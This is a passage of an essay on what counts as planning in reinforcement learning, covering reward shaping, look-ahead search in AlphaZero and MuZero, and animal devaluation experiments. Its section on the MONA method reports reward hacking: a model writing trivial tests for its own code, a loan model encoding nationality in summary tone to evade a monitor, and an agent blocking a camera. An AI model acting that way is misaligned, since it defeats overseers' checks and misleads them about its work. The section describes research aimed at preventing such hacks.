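$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, every path from S0 loses the same amount, Φ(S0). As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by going around it. The potential at the end must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If it were 100, taking would be worth 84 and investing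 81, so the system would take just to reach the end sooner.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from rescaling, potentials are the only way to change the rewards for moving between states without risking a change in the best policy. A designer who knows more about the environment may have other safe options.

Potentials can also make a sacrifice look bigger. With a potential of −20 at S1 and zero everywhere else, investing gives a reward of −19 and collecting gives 30. Investing is still worth 8 in total and taking 2, but the learner now gives up 21 at the first step instead of 3. This doesn't make it a better planner, so the size of a sacrifice is a poor measure of planning.

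The short-sighted learner invests because the designer has already estimated what S1 leads to. The estimate can be rough, since any potential above about 3.3 at S1 is enough, but someone has to supply it because the learner's training does not produce it.

A designer can also put the same information into the learner's starting estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose Q-values start at the potentials makes the same updates as a learner with shaped rewards. For a broad class of policies, an observer could not tell the two learners apart by their behavior. In the example, the estimates for taking and investing would both start at 8, and the estimate for collecting at 10. The first time the system takes, it receives 2, and the estimate for taking falls from 8 to 5. When it invests, the target is −1 + 9 = 8, so the estimate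 for investing stays at 8.

This system soon invests every time, but it has learned only that taking is worse than the designer guessed. Its learning rule is still sensitive to later reward, and would have corrected the designer's estimate of 8 for investing if that had been wrong. So the system probably passes Dung's test for minimal planning, even though the designer supplied the figure that makes the sacrifice worthwhile.

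Dung could reply that his test concerns a system's goals, and that shaping rewards are only a training aid. On this view, the short-sighted learner does give something up, since the task itself gives a reward of 2 for taking. But it is unclear how an observer would know this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping with potentials changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Somebody who sees only that a system invests therefore cannot tell whether the rewards were 2, −1 and 10 or −6, 0 and 0. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, and conclude that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on a frame of reference that the observer chooses.

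The argument here doesn't require such a strong conclusion. Engineers can look up the reward function of a system they built, and biologists have independent reasons to think that a hungry animal wants food. But observers need this information from a source other than the behaviour itself before they can count the behaviour as a sacrifice.

### Planning with nothing to give up

A system can also plan without giving anything up. Suppose investing paid 3 at once, and everything else stayed the same. A look-ahead system would compare 2 with 3 + 9 = 12 and invest. A system that considered only the next reward would also invest, because 3 is more than 2. Neither gives up any immediate reward, but only the look-ahead system has worked out the later consequences.

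Many standard planning problems don't require giving up reward now for more later. In Go, if the only reward is for winning, no move in the middle of the game earns more immediate reward than any other. AlphaGo can simulate many continuations without ever passing up a reward. A chess player who sacrifices her queen to force checkmate seems to give up reward, but she does so only if captured pieces count as reward. If only winning counts, the queen was valuable only because it could help her win.

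None of this contradicts Dung, who treats giving up reward now for more later as a sign of planning but not a requirement for it. Still, researchers who looked only for this sign would miss many planners.

### Caring about the future and computing it

There are two quite different ways to measure how far ahead a system plans. One is the *discount horizon*, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. It comes from adding up the weights that a learner gives to successive rewards:

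$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the choice. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its value, but a reward of 1,000 at that distance is still worth about 5, which outweighs an immediate reward of 2.

The other measure is the depth of look-ahead, the number of steps a system works through before it acts. The two can come apart completely, as the invest-or-take task shows:

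| System | γ | Steps computed before acting | Choice in S0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Q-learner | 0.9 | 0 | Invest |
| Trained Q-learner | 0 | 0 | Take |
| Look-ahead | 0.9 | 1 | Take |
| Look-ahead | 0.9 | 2 | Invest |
| Look-ahead | 0 | 2 | Take |

The look-ahead systems here have no stored values. The system that looks one step ahead takes the immediate reward despite its long discount horizon, because its look-ahead stops before reaching the later reward of 10. The system in the last row computes the 10 correctly but then multiplies it by zero.

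A Q-learner can learn to pursue distant rewards without any look-ahead. Suppose that after investing, it must walk 50 steps down a corridor to collect the 10. With γ at 0.99, investing is still worth about 5, so after enough training the system will invest and walk to the end every time. It consistently gives up a nearer reward for a distant one, so it seems to pass Dung's test for long-term planning. Yet at each step it only looks up which action has the highest number.

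Looking further ahead does not always lead to better decisions. In an example from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a learner that considers one step earns 91, the highest possible return, while a learner that considers two steps earns −91. The second learner takes a path that looks better over two steps but turns out much worse in the end. A system that considers every step to the end would avoid this mistake.

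### Removing later reward from training

The same paper, from Google DeepMind, tests what happens when developers stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. It focuses on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take more than one step. For instance, a system that writes an exam and then sits it could learn to write an easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward for a high mark also reinforces the earlier choice to write an easy exam.

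MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In this method, training evaluates each action only by the reward at that step, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. An overseer makes up for the lost foresight by adding an approval reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The policy therefore maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the ordinary immediate reward and r^A is the approval. In the invest-or-take task, an overseer who thinks S1 is worth 10 could give 9 points of approval for investing and none for taking. The totals would be 8 and 2, and a learner that considers only one step would invest.

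Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. They prove that if the approval equals the value of what the best policy could still earn, training on one step at a time finds the best policy for the whole task. However, the overseer must base the approval on a prediction, not on what the action led to. Otherwise, later outcomes would again influence the training of earlier actions.

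They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same reward at each step for both methods.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

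In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4 for the decision. The ordinary learner beat this without alerting the monitor by describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA learner scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

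The third was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Learners with a long optimisation horizon found this trick, while the MONA learner pushed in a single box as intended. A further experiment started with a network that already blocked the camera every time, and MONA training removed the habit, so MONA can undo this behaviour as well as keep a learner from discovering it.

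Looking for sacrifice as a sign of planning would have identified only one of these two agents, although both learned to prepare for a later reward. The agent that blocks the camera delays its first point and loses 0.01 for every extra step. The agent that writes trivial tests gives up almost nothing, because a trivial test can be just as correct as a good one.

The evidence has limits. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve its code. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same, which suggests that the model learned little from the monitor's reward. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected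 ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the agents settled into the same competitive bidding under both methods.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. It also stops a system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players. They presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

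### What the sacrifice is evidence of

A system that learned to invest through MONA would make the same sacrifice as the Q-learner, but its training would not have taken account of the later reward of 10. The overseer would have done that instead. Under Butlin's conditions, this is not learning from instrumental value, so this training alone would not make the system a minimal planner.

Setting γ to zero is not enough to guarantee this. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then based the approval on what happened. The learner again began to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. Each summary still received its reward immediately, but the reward now depended on what the summary led to. Minimal planning depends on whether an action's real consequences affect the feedback, and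 the discount factor is only one of the things that determine this.

MONA also does not rule out planning in a stronger sense. A capable language model might work out where an action would lead in order to predict whether the overseer would approve of it. It would then be looking ahead even though its training ignored later rewards. Like the case of the route finder that has learned nothing, this example suggests that a system could look ahead without planning in the minimal sense, so minimal planning is not simply a first step towards look-ahead.

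Dung's behavioural test therefore works best alongside his suggestion to look at how a system was trained. If a system consistently accepts less of the reward it was trained on, and learned to do so because of what came later, then it plans in the minimal sense. For most reinforcement learners, the training method already makes this likely, and the sacrifice confirms that the training worked. The sacrifice does not show that the system represents the later reward when it acts, or that it would detect the reward's absence. For example, the Q-learner in the corridor would still set off on its 50 steps if someone had just emptied the box at the end.

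## Strong planning: working out consequences before acting

The Q-learner in the corridor walks to an empty box because it never works out where its steps lead. A system with *look-ahead* works this out before it acts. Starting from its current state, it uses a model of the environment to compute which states and rewards would follow from different courses of action, usually over several steps, and picks an action by comparing the results.

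The definition includes timing because a system can also use a model between actions, to improve the estimates it will look up later. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes *decision-time planning*, which uses a model to select actions, from *background planning*, which uses it to update a policy. Sutton and Barto's definition of planning covers both, but only decision-time planning is look-ahead.

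### Trying every course of action

The simplest kind of look-ahead is the kind R-Max uses, which tries everything up to a fixed number of steps, d. It works out the value of each action from the values of the actions that could come after it:

$$Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')$$

Here r(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for action a in state s, and Q₀ is zero for every action. The sum covers all the states that might follow, and we take the maximum because we assume the system will choose the best action in whichever state it reaches.

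Suppose the coffee robot's grinder jams one time in ten and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A search of depth d = 3 leaves two steps after grinding. If the grinder works, the robot can use them to brew and serve, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it jams, two steps are too few to make coffee, so the best option is to hand over the biscuit for a reward of 2. Grinding is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2) = 7.47. A search of depth 4 leaves time to grind again after a jam and gives 7.96, which is closer to the true value of about 8.0.

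Looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation. With b actions in every state, there are b^d sequences of d moves to check. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, has five actions, so looking ten moves ahead means checking nearly ten million sequences. On an empty Go board, there are over 46 million ways to play just the first three stones.

A system can avoid much of this work by stopping the search early and using a stored estimate of how good the last state is. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that if these estimates were perfect, looking one step ahead would be enough. Searching deeper compensates for errors in the estimates, so most successful planners combine look-ahead with stored estimates.

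### Tree search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which concentrates on the most promising lines of play. For any position, a neural network gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The network also estimates the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

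Before each move, AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations. Each one has four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the highest-scoring move at each point, until reaching a move the search has not tried.
2. Use the rules of the game to work out the position that this move leads to, and add it to the tree.
3. Get the network's move probabilities and estimated outcome for the new position.
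4. Use that estimate to update the average value of every move on the path, and add one to the number of times the search has tried each.

A simple form of the score in step 1 is:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q(s, a) is the move's average value so far, and P(s, a) is the probability the network gave it. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search keeps trying a move, so the search tries other moves too.

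Suppose a player can make move A or move B, the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and c is 1. The first simulation tries A and gets an estimate of 0.1. A's score is now 0.1 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.45, while B, whose average counts as zero until the search tries it, scores 0.3. The next simulation therefore follows A one move deeper. It finds a strong reply for the opponent, worth −0.5 to the player, and A's average drops to −0.2. A now scores about 0.13 and B about 0.42, so the search turns to B and gets an estimate of 0.4. After three simulations, B has the higher average, although the network initially favored A.

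When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search tried each move, and its estimates of who will win to match who won, so later searches start from better guesses.

### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero gets the rules of the game from its programmers, just as the route finder gets its map. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which runs a similar search with a model it has learned.

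MuZero's network has three parts. The first converts observations into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and gives probabilities for the next action. The search can then run as before, but it moves between hidden states instead of board positions.

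To train the model, the researchers feed it the actions MuZero took in recorded play, five steps at a time. They adjust the network so that its predictions match the rewards MuZero received, the returns that followed and the moves the search favored. The training doesn't require a hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, it achieved higher average scores than R2D2, the best earlier system, which was model-free. A version of MuZero with no search, trained by Q-learning instead of the usual method, learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

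It is less clear in what sense MuZero represents the future. Its hidden states only need to contain what helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so the rewards shape which features of the world they represent. If the colour of the background never affects the score, for example, the model can ignore it.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values also shape which possibilities people consider. She imagines Masha, who has given up her religion but still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. Masha no longer endorses the dietary laws, but they still determine which options she considers. This influence of values complicates Dung's definition of the higher level of goal-directedness, which requires *independent* representations of how good outcomes are and of what leads to them. MuZero predicts rewards separately from states,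 but the states depend on what was rewarded in training.

This may make little difference to how well MuZero plays. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but it behaved much the same.

### Is looking ahead acting for reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward with a model are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. From the part of the argument that Dung quotes, it goes roughly like this:

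1. These systems represent what their actions lead to and how valuable the resulting states are.
2. Given a system's goals, such facts count in favour of some of its actions.
3. The system uses its representations of these facts to choose what to do.
4. Choosing an action on the basis of facts that count in its favour is acting for a reason.
5. So these systems act for reasons.

The coffee robot with cached values fails at the first step, since it doesn't represent what grinding leads to.

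Dung rejects the fourth step. He thinks the argument describes only goal-directed control, which his theory already covers under goal-directedness. Philosophers usually hold that reasons must belong to the agent as a whole, and he worries that the argument would count calculations in the motor system as reasons, even though a person can neither experience nor reflect on them. For instance, many researchers believe that when someone grabs a falling leaf, her brain predicts the sensations each motor command will produce. It would be strange to call those predictions her reasons for grabbing the leaf.

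This is a good objection to the fourth step as it stands, but less clearly to calling a chess program's search a source of reasons. The motor predictions belong to one part of a person, who has other beliefs and purposes, whereas the search determines everything the chess program does. Dung's sufficient condition, that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, is also demanding. A toddler who pushes a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits seems to have a reason, even if she can't yet reflect on it.

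The disagreement is partly about words, since Butlin accepts that philosophers often use "intentional action" to mean something more demanding. Both philosophers agree that forward search gives a system a capacity that cached values do not.

### Planning that raises a different score

If look-ahead is goal-directed control, it raises a system's score for goal-directedness and not for planning. A Q-learner and a look-ahead system that have both learned the invest-or-take task with γ at 0.9 could then have the same planning score, because both have a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and pursue the later reward. Yet only the look-ahead system does what the textbooks call decision-time planning.

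Goal-directed control needs only one step, as when an animal presses a lever because it expects a pellet and wants one. The Q-learner in the corridor pursues a distant reward without representing any outcome. It therefore makes sense to score the two abilities separately.

But a search many moves deep requires both, and Dung counts AlphaGo's simulations as a sign of planning. The simplest fix would be to count look-ahead over several steps towards planning as well as goal-directedness. He already describes the dimensions as partly related. The change would not affect which system ranks higher overall, because the look-ahead system is ahead on goal-directedness and no worse on planning either way. Without the change, no one could tell from a planning score whether a system can work out that a distant reward has gone.

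### Devaluing the reward

A trained Q-learner and a look-ahead system both invest as long as the rewards stay the same. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing something and observing what they do before they have had time to relearn. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food.

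Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group, which had an aversion to a different food. Since pressing produced no food, they couldn't have learned during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so merely having a food aversion doesn't explain the difference. The rats seem to have connected pressing with a particular food and used what they now knew about that food.

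The invest-or-take task allows the same test. Suppose both systems have learned to invest. An experimenter then places them directly in S1 until they learn that collecting there now yields 0. Neither system invests during this time.

Back in S0, the look-ahead system computes −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 for investing. Taking is worth 2, so it takes at once. The Q-learner has lowered its estimate for collecting to 0, but its estimate for investing is still 8, so it invests. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate then changes as follows:

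$$8 + 0.5(-1 + 0 - 8) = 3.5$$

This is still more than 2, so it invests again:

$$3.5 + 0.5(-1 + 0 - 3.5) = 1.25$$

Only now does it take. It has made the same mistake twice, although it had all the information it needed before the first one.

MuZero might not pass this test, even though it uses search. In S1, it forms a hidden state from what it observes, but when it evaluates investing from S0, it predicts a hidden state for S1. Its training does not require the two to match, so learning in S1 that collecting pays nothing might not change what it predicts from S0.

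### When animals fail the test

Animals do not always behave like look-ahead systems. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had developed an aversion to sucrose pellets kept choosing the correct lever and pressed it as much as other rats while pressing produced no pellets. Once pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the others. A system with cached values would be expected to behave this way, because it has to experience the bad result of an action before it changes its estimate of the action's value.

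How long an animal has trained may matter. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill of either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different one. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had filled up on the earned flavour.

An animal can also pass this test for one action and fail it for another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The first action corresponds to investing in the invest-or-take task, and the second to taking. Immediately after a session in which the sequence earned them sucrose, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off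 the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

Failing a devaluation test does not by itself show that an animal lacks look-ahead, so the rats may still have been looking two steps ahead. In a second experiment, the researchers made all the rats ill after the sucrose and then let half of them taste it again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues take this to mean that a rat must taste the food again to learn its new value before this affects actions further from the reward. A rat could therefore look ahead to the sucrose and still fail the test because it is using an old value for it.

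### Hidden learning and detours

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, had argued decades earlier that rats learn the layout of a maze and not just a series of rewarded turns. In experiments published in 1930, he and Charles Honzik compared rats that found food at the end of a maze every day with rats that found none until the eleventh day. The second group made many more errors until food appeared, then almost immediately made as few as the first group.

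This is called *latent learning*, because the rats had learned something that their behaviour did not yet show. A Q-learner without reward would have had nothing to learn from during the first ten days. After finding food once, it would raise its estimate for the last turn and then need more runs to spread that value back through the maze. Being taken out of the maze may have been a small reward in itself, but that would not easily explain such a sudden improvement.

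Tolman and Honzik also tested detours by giving rats a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their final stretch. When a barrier blocked the short path before this stretch, rats generally went back and took the medium path. When the barrier was on the shared stretch, they tended to choose the long path, even though they normally preferred the medium one. They had reached the barrier only by the short path, but acted as if they knew that it blocked the medium path too.

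A detour tests something different from devaluation. The food is as good as ever, but an action no longer leads where it used to.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people make a series of paired choices for money. In each round, a person first chose between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own coloured screen, but 30 per cent of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. The person then made a second choice on that screen, and this choice might pay out. The chances of a payout drifted slowly throughout the experiment, so people had to keep learning.

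Rounds in which an unusual transition leads to a payout help distinguish using a model from repeating rewarded actions. Suppose the left symbol leads to green 70% of the time and to pink 30%, and the right symbol does the reverse. A person chooses left, lands on pink, and wins. If she repeats rewarded actions, she will be more likely to choose left again, but if she uses a model, she will be more likely to choose right, because right leads to pink more often. If the win raises her estimate of pink's value by 10 cents, it raises the value of choosing right by 7 cents and of choosing left by only 3.

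People used both model-free and model-based methods. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a payout, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* also reports a mixture, with no significant link between its proportions and the severity of participants' alcohol use disorder.

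Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region closely associated with learning from reward, reflected both model-free and model-based values, although they had expected it to follow only the model-free ones. The activity was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against a neat division of the brain into one system that plans and another that stores habits.

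### Using a model between actions

The two-step task shows that people use a model, but it doesn't show when they use it. They might work out the consequences before each choice, or update stored values after each payout and look them up next time. Either method would lead them to choose right.

*Dyna*, Richard Sutton's method, works in the second way. After each real action, the system updates its Q-values and its model. It then uses the model to generate imagined experience and learns from this by ordinary Q-learning. To act, it just looks up the action with the highest value.

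In the invest-or-take task, Dyna could use the time after its visit to S1 to simulate investing. In its model, investing gives a reward of −1 and leads to S1, where there is now nothing to collect. Two simulated attempts lower its estimate of the value of investing from 8 to 3.5 and then to 1.25. When it returns to S0, it takes immediately, as a look-ahead system would. Devaluation is therefore evidence of look-ahead only if the system had no chance to update its values beforehand.

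*Experience replay*, which DQN uses, is similar but needs no learned model. The system stores records of its past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. One record might be of investing, which cost 1 and led to S1. If the system replays this record after learning that S1 is now worthless, its estimate for investing falls just as Dyna's does. However, it may also have old records in which collecting paid 10. Unless the system discards them, replaying them would raise its estimate for collecting again.

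Another possible advantage of a learned model over stored records is that it can predict what would happen in situations the system has not encountered. Young (2024) gives experimental and theoretical evidence that methods that learn a model can make better use of what designers already know about how the world is structured than methods that learn values directly.

Sutton and Barto classify Dyna as planning, but it doesn't look ahead in the sense used here. It uses a model when learning values, but not when choosing actions. Even when a look-ahead system behaves the same way, it differs from Dyna because it can work out what to do once it reaches a situation, while Dyna has to prepare in advance.

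### Storing where actions lead

The *successor representation* is another halfway case. For each action, it stores how often the system can expect to take every other action afterwards, with later ones counting for less. It stores the rewards separately. To value an action, it multiplies each expected count by that action's reward and adds up the results.

An extra state in the invest-or-take task shows what this method can and cannot do. Investing still costs 1 and leads to S1, but the only action there is now "continue", which pays nothing and leads to S2. Collecting in S2 pays 10. With γ at 0.9, the successor representation stores a count of 1 for investing itself, 0.9 for continuing and 0.81 for collecting. The value of investing is therefore:

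$$1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 7.1$$

An experimenter could now change the task in two ways. In the first, the system visits only S2 and learns that collecting gives a reward of 0. Using the successor representation, it replaces 10 with 0, values investing at −1, and takes at once. In the second, the system visits only S1 and learns that continuing now ends the episode. Collecting still gives a reward of 10, but investing no longer leads to it. The system still uses its outdated stored count of 0.81, so it values investing at 7.1 and invests.

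With a learning rate of 0.5 and no replay, the systems behave as follows when they return to S0:

| System | After collecting drops to 0 | After continuing leads nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Invests four times, then takes | Invests twice, then takes |
| Successor representation | Takes at once | Invests twice, then takes |
| Look-ahead, three steps | Takes at once | Takes at once |

The Q-learner does worst when collecting loses its value, because that change has to propagate back through two states and each real attempt moves it only part of the way.

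The successor representation could also explain latent learning. A rat that had stored where each turn tends to lead would need to learn only that there was now food at the end. But the successor representation could not by itself explain detours, because a barrier changes where the turns lead. Detours are therefore better evidence of look-ahead than devaluation or latent learning, although a rat that had time to update its stored values with a model might also find a detour without looking ahead when it chose.

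### How much does look-ahead help?

A system may look ahead without gaining much from it. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by removing MuZero's search from different parts of its training and use. The eight tasks included Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They measured performance on a scale where an untrained system scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100 per cent.

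| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (its model looks only one step ahead, to help it learn) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Working out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from using search in training. Once the network has learned from many searches, its first guesses are usually good enough. Search after training made a large difference only in small-board Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a jointed arm upright. Deep search was often unnecessary even in training, and looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

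The original tests of MuZero show a similar contrast. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played well without searching, and that performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. In Go, it kept improving as they extended its search time to 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as a system in which search improves learning, which in turn improves later search.

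More search can even lower performance. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained systems run 625 simulations before each action, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because small errors in the model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. An exhaustive search did far worse than no search. It considered moves that the network would not normally choose, and the network's estimates of where those moves led were unreliable.

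Most of these tests used the same tasks the systems had trained on, where cached values should already be good. Look-ahead matters more when something changes, as in a devaluation test, but the experiments did not change the rewards after training. The results therefore do not show that look-ahead is nearly useless after training.

The surroundings did change in one game, a simplified Pac-Man. Systems trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes were then tested in new ones. Search helped slightly with the learned model and somewhat more with a perfect simulator, but much less than training on the new mazes would have. Even with perfect predictions, the search depended on the network to estimate how good each position was, and the network had learned to do this in other mazes.

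## Learned flexibility and hard-wired action sequences

An animal or machine can carry out a long series of useful steps without planning any of them. The usual example is the digger wasp. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there, goes into the burrow as if to inspect it, comes out and pulls the cricket in. She then lays her eggs beside the cricket, which will feed her young, and closes the burrow.

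In the popular version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside her burrow. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The experimenter can repeat this forty times, and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett retold or referred to the story for thirty years.

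Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the forty repetitions in 1879, and found that it leaves out half of what Fabre reported. At another colony of the same species, Fabre saw the wasps drag the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version became the standard one, probably took the story from a popular biology book. The same paragraph of that book mentions an American wasp that stopped repeating the routine, but Wooldridge left her out.

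Later experiments were just as mixed. In the most systematic one, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of a related genus use the visit to turn around inside the burrow, and must learn to turn at the entrance instead before they can skip it.

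A digger wasp can also do much more than the story suggests. One species that Keijzer discusses looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Researchers changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and found that a single inspection affected how many more the wasp brought that day and even the next.

This shows that a hard-wired sequence can be flexible, but not that she plans. She may have inherited a rule that makes her bring more caterpillars when she finds few.

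The greylag goose is a clearer case of rigidity. When an egg rolls out of her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour, found that if the egg disappeared on the way, she kept pulling until her bill reached the nest. But she stopped making the small sideways movements that normally keep the egg on course, so only part of the behaviour depended on the egg. Lorenz called sequences like the pull *fixed action patterns*. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* notes that researchers now rarely use the term, although animals do behave in stereotyped ways that are typical of their species, apparently without learning them.

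Butlin describes an artificial counterpart to hard-wired action sequences, a robot programmed for one particular maze. If someone walls off a passage, the robot drives into the wall.

### Why require learning?

Dung excludes such sequences from planning because nobody learned them. His argument is short:

1. Planning adds to a system's agency only if it comes with at least a little flexibility.
2. This flexibility requires that the system can learn what is useful for what, so that its representations of these relations are not all hard-wired.
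3. So acting in line with such relations counts only if the system has learned to do so.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A system may be able to learn but not have learned anything yet, or it may have learned in the past and since lost the ability. The second premise is also open to doubt, since the wasp that brings more caterpillars to an empty nest has some flexibility whether or not she learned it.

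Dung takes the requirement from Butlin, who takes it from Dretske. Butlin reports an objection that Dennett raised in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). Dennett asks why learning has to connect an internal state to a response, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection.

Butlin gives two replies. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for instance, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying. It shows that dropping the requirement has an unwelcome result, but not what learning contributes. The second reply is that agents should have some independence from their designers' knowledge. Butlin admits that a full justification would take more work and grants Dretske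 the point so that he can discuss something else.

Butlin is also not entirely consistent about this. His formal definition of agency requires learning. But in his introduction he says that having a goal takes a history of "learning or selection" of a particular kind, so some products of evolution might qualify. In his conclusion he says that an agent's dispositions must come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. The route finder from earlier would seem to qualify under that wording, since it compares routes by where they lead.

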